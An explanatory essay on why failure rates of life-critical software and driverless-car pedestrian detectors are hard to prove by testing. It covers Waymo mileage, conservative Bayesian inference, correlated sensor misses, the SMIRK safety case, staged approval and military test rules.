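### Three billion hours without a failure

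For life-critical systems, designers often aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, a test has to run for N hours without a failure, where

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^N = 0.05

This gives N ≈ 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. Ten thousand units running day and night would need 34 years. A million units would need about four months, but a company with a million units in use has already deployed its product.

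Butler and Finelli made this argument for flight software at NASA in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run ten thousand copies for 114 years before they could expect to see one failure.

They also examined whether testers could fix errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years of testing. A falling error rate over successive versions of a person detector is just as weak a basis for claims about a version ten or so releases later.

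Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. They also found that combining tests with evidence about the design helps, but not enough to demonstrate such low failure rates.

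According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, even though the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Test miles for driverless cars

Matching the safety of human drivers is a less extreme target, but still a hard one. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they do no worse. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

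Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of test driving could support claims about injury rates, because injuries are much more common than deaths. They concluded that test driving alone can't prove before release that vehicles are safe from fatal crashes, and called for rules that can change as evidence comes in.

Waymo has since driven almost the distance they specified. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit them, according to the Tucson newspaper report *Data*. The rule of 3 assumes no deaths. If this is the only death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal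 crashes separately.

The evidence on injured pedestrians is much stronger. Through March 2026, Waymo counted six crashes that injured a pedestrian, against 81 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 84 to 97 percent. The 81 includes a correction for crashes that people don't report to police, but without it the expected number would still be about 55.

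This record supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on those streets. It doesn't give the person detector's miss rate, because the car's other software, its speed and the pedestrians also helped prevent crashes. It doesn't cover snow either, which the cities in the comparison rarely get. Above all, it came from cars already carrying passengers, so nobody could have used it to approve them. Waymo calls the comparison retrospective and relies on a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

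### Adding a prior belief

Less testing is needed if the assessor already has good reason to trust the system. Bayesian statistics combines such a belief, called a prior, with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor can really justify that much detail. If the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details the assessor made up.

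Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only part of their prior beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) set out an early version, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driverless cars. In the 2020 paper, the assessor states a target failure rate, their confidence that the system already meets it, and a floor, which is the lowest failure rate any such system could achieve. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

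If the test has no failures, the worst case is simple. Either the system only just meets its target, or it is only just worse than the claimed limit. Each trial without a failure shifts the odds slightly towards the better system. After n such trials, the odds have grown by a factor of about

e^((claimed limit − target) × n)

Suppose an assessor wants 95 percent confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. The car was designed to be 100 times safer, and the assessor is already 90 percent confident that it meets that target. The test then has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With 10 percent prior confidence, it takes 476 million. The method needs fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million only if the assessor starts with at least about 49 percent confidence.

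The same formula works for a pedestrian detector. Suppose the maker claims that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters and designed it to miss one in 10,000.

| Confidence, before the test, that the detector meets its design target | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| No prior used (classical test) | 2,995 |

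These encounters have to be independent, as in a classical test. However many there are, they can't support a claim stricter than the design target, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that target.

A single miss makes the required test much longer. If the assessor has said only that no detector can do better than one miss in a million, the worst case includes a nearly perfect detector, for which any miss would be extraordinary. A miss is therefore strong evidence against the detector being good. In the example with 90 percent prior confidence, one miss raises the required number of encounters from 830 to about 7,660, compared with about 4,740 in a classical test that allows one miss. A strong prior therefore shortens the test relative to the classical one if there are no misses, but lengthens it if there is one.

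Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that an assessor who knows whether a failure was a false alarm or a miss may end up with much less confidence than one who knows only that something failed. Under the weakest prior they studied, a single failure of known type cut confidence to zero, and no amount of later success could restore it. This happened because the prior allowed for a good system that almost never makes that type of error. Confidence could recover when the assessor set a separate floor for each type of error. Records that lump false alarms and misses together can therefore make a system look safer than the full records would, even when the assessor uses a cautious method.

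### Where the belief could come from

The lower bound on the error rate is easy to defend for a learned detector. Salako and Muhammad cite benchmarks in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors. The confidence that the detector meets its target is much harder to justify, and the result depends mostly on that number.

With conventional software, an assessor might look at how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved free of serious faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect driving software based on machine learning to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by established methods. But the 90 percent then applies to the car with its backup and is little evidence about the detector.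 A backup that can't recognise pedestrians can't compensate when the detector misses one.

The maker's track record is another possible source for this probability. If 18 of its last 20 detectors met their targets in later use, a 90 percent chance that the new one will too might be reasonable. But those detectors would need to resemble the new one in training data, sensors and conditions of use, and the maker would need to have counted their misses in service. Hasan and colleagues found that a detector's miss rate can rise several-fold in a new place, so benchmark results are a poor substitute for those counts.

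Simulation could also supply some confidence, but gains in simulated conditions can disappear in real ones, as they did for the thermal detectors. An assessor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as would happen if a clean test persuaded the expert to state 90 percent confidence and was then entered into the formula.

Evidence from one place can partly support a claim about another. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to a second. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the belief that the second city is probably no worse is weaker than the assessor's grounds for trusting the car in the first.

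Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through an example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Adverse scenarios made up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the researchers took this as grounds for 90 percent confidence that summer was no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without failure could then replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raised confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and adding more winter scenarios barely helped. This is a favourable case because the car moved to easier conditions. A maker that tests in summer and sells in winter would find it hard to justify 90 percent confidence that winter was no worse.

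### Two sensors are not one in a million

Makers often try to reach a low failure rate by combining two ordinary components. If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 1,000, and the car brakes when either detects someone, the pair misses one in a million, provided the misses are independent. If even a small share of the misses have a common cause, they can account for most of the people the pair misses.

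| Share of each sensor's misses that the other shares | Miss rate of the pair |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If two sensors share a tenth of their misses, they both miss 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Reducing the misses they don't share then hardly matters, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared ones.

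Butler and Finelli analysed this for software that several teams write separately from one specification. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures really happened once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal one, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

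A camera and a lidar differ more than two programs written to the same specification do, because a camera depends on ambient light and a lidar emits its own. But some of the same things can make both fail, such as dense fog, a parked van blocking the view, or a child too small to cover many pixels or return many laser points. If engineers train the software for both sensors on the same recorded drives, both may also do badly on people who rarely appear in those recordings.

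Measuring how often a lidar also misses the people a camera misses takes as much testing as measuring the pair's joint miss rate directly. To show that the lidar shares fewer than 1 percent of the camera's misses, a tester needs about 300 camera misses in which the lidar found the person every time. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters, the same number the rule of 3 requires to show a joint miss rate below 1 in 100,000. Testers can find shared weaknesses with less effort by checking the lidar in conditions where the camera tends to fail, such as fog or glare. But they can calculate an overall rate from those tests only if they know how often such conditions occur and haven't overlooked any others.

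### SMIRK's safety case

A safety case has to connect error statistics to a decision about a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for claims to specify the properties and circumstances they cover. Statistics can support some steps in a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as one way to do this, and notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing required to a feasible amount.

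Few companies publish a full safety case. Markus Borg, Kasper Socha and colleagues in Sweden published one in 2022 for SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that works from the system's safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment.

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately small: a straight rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The radar first finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A neural network, YOLOv5, then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and the car brakes if it finds one on a collision course. The safety case turns this task into requirements for the network, including:

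| What the requirement covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | at least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | at most 7% |
| False alarms within 80 metres | at most 1 per 1,000 images |
| Runs of five images, or half a second, with more than one miss | at most 1% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm |

The limit on runs of images is the strictest requirement on misses. A detector that missed 7 percent of images at random would miss more than one image in about 4 percent of runs, four times the 1 percent limit. But the limit doesn't rule out the worst failure, which is missing a pedestrian in every image until it is too late to stop. At 70 km/h, the car takes about two seconds, or 20 images, to go from 80 metres from the pedestrian to the last point at which it can stop. If all the bad runs came from the same people, a detector could meet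 the limit and still miss one pedestrian in 100 in all 20 images. Ruling that out requires a limit on missed encounters, tested on hundreds of independent pedestrians.

The team generated its images in the simulator, which labels every pedestrian exactly and lets testers vary distance, direction and speed. They kept the final test data separate from the training data and checked groups such as children separately. But the simulator has only a handful of digital people on one kind of road, so thousands of images amount to far fewer independent trials. Low error rates there show that the network learned the simulated domain, but not that it would recognise people on a real road, and the team doesn't claim that in its safety case.

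SMIRK also has a guard against unfamiliar inputs. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild pictures like those in the training data. It rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large error marks an input as out of distribution. The team tested the guard on simple geometric shapes placed on the road. When the guard rejects a picture, SMIRK doesn't brake, which prevents needless braking when the first network mistakes an object for a person. But the guard might also reject a real pedestrian who looks unlike the training examples, such as someone in a wheelchair, and turn a correct detection into a miss.

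Several steps in SMIRK's argument need support other than error counts. The argument needs evidence that detecting 93 percent of pedestrians at 80 metres is enough to prevent collisions, which depends on brakes, tyres and reaction time, and that the hazard analysis left nothing out. The car also needs a way to recognise that it has left the straight rural road, because the measured rates apply only on that road. A stronger case could verify some of these steps by calculation or inspection, which is the main argument for using a safety case rather than an error rate alone.

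The main objection is that a persuasive document can hide a weak step in its argument. The company seeking approval usually writes the case, and a reader may not notice a hazard that it omits. Uber's design for Tempe, for example, overlooked the hazard of people crossing mid-block. An independent reviewer can look for such gaps, and a case that makes each claim explicit at least gives the reviewer specific claims to challenge.

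### Approval in stages

If nobody can prove a low failure rate before release, a regulator can limit the harm while evidence accumulates. A company might begin with safety drivers, then run a few empty cars in one district by day, and later add nights, rain and other cities. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version, "confidence bootstrapping", in which failure-free operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead.

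Littlewood and Strigini's result gives a rough idea of how fast to expand deployment. A system with 10 million miles and no failure has about a 50 percent chance of covering another 10 million without one, and about a 91 percent chance of covering the next million. If each step is 10 percent longer than the last, seven steps roughly double the total distance, and the chance of completing all seven without a failure is again about 50 percent. Small steps let the regulator stop after the first failure, while few people are exposed, but they don't make the system safer.

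The most serious objection to staging is that it experiments on pedestrians without their consent. Staging also works only if the company reports failures honestly and quickly. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report.

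### Updates after approval

A tested error rate applies only to the software version that was tested. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, one unchanged version would need about 16 months to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. An operator that changes its software more often than that will never collect enough miles on any one version.

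Zhao and colleagues treat an update like a move to another city. Miles driven before the update still count as evidence, but how much depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Engineers can rerun old tests to look for new errors, and a detector that fixes ten known misses without adding any has probably improved. But if its miss rate on some rare kind of pedestrian rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, a few thousand test cases would probably not show the increase.

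Requiring full approval again after every update would delay safety fixes, so some rules let companies get planned changes approved in advance. Under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. But the assessor then approves a procedure, such as retraining on new images and passing a fixed test, without seeing the versions it will produce. A fixed test also becomes less informative as engineers tune the software to it, so each update needs a fresh sample drawn by someone other than those engineers, which costs more.

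### What monitoring can see

Staged approval and updates both depend on noticing failures after release, but many failures go unrecorded. If a car misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, its log shows an uneventful drive. When a safety monitor makes the car brake, the log shows that nobody got hurt but not whether anyone would have been. Salako and Muhammad point out that estimating what would have happened without the braking requires a model, which may itself be wrong. Reviewers can label a random sample of drives by hand, but they need thousands of encounters to find a few rare misses.

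Even when regulators receive crash reports, they often lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that US companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS estimated from this data that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, but 4 percent more in Austin, according to Clubic. If a less successful company did not publish its mileage, outsiders could not calculate its crash rate.

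### Testing military systems

Military buyers face the same problem, with fewer trials and an opponent trying to defeat the system. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. It requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. Under the directive, a system may also need retesting if its operation changes, for example through machine learning. The department's 2024 and 2025 guidance for AI-enabled systems treats testing as continuing after forces receive the system.

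These requirements are sensible for a detector that has to tell people from vehicles or soldiers from civilians, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Ten field trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 26 percent. Simulation can add thousands of trials, but simulated conditions differ from real ones. An enemy can also read about the tests and choose camouflage or decoys that the testers never tried.

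Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to waive its special review in cases of urgent military need, and the pressure to field an untested system is greatest in war. The guidance also depends on having enough independent testers. In May 2025 the US defence secretary cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half.
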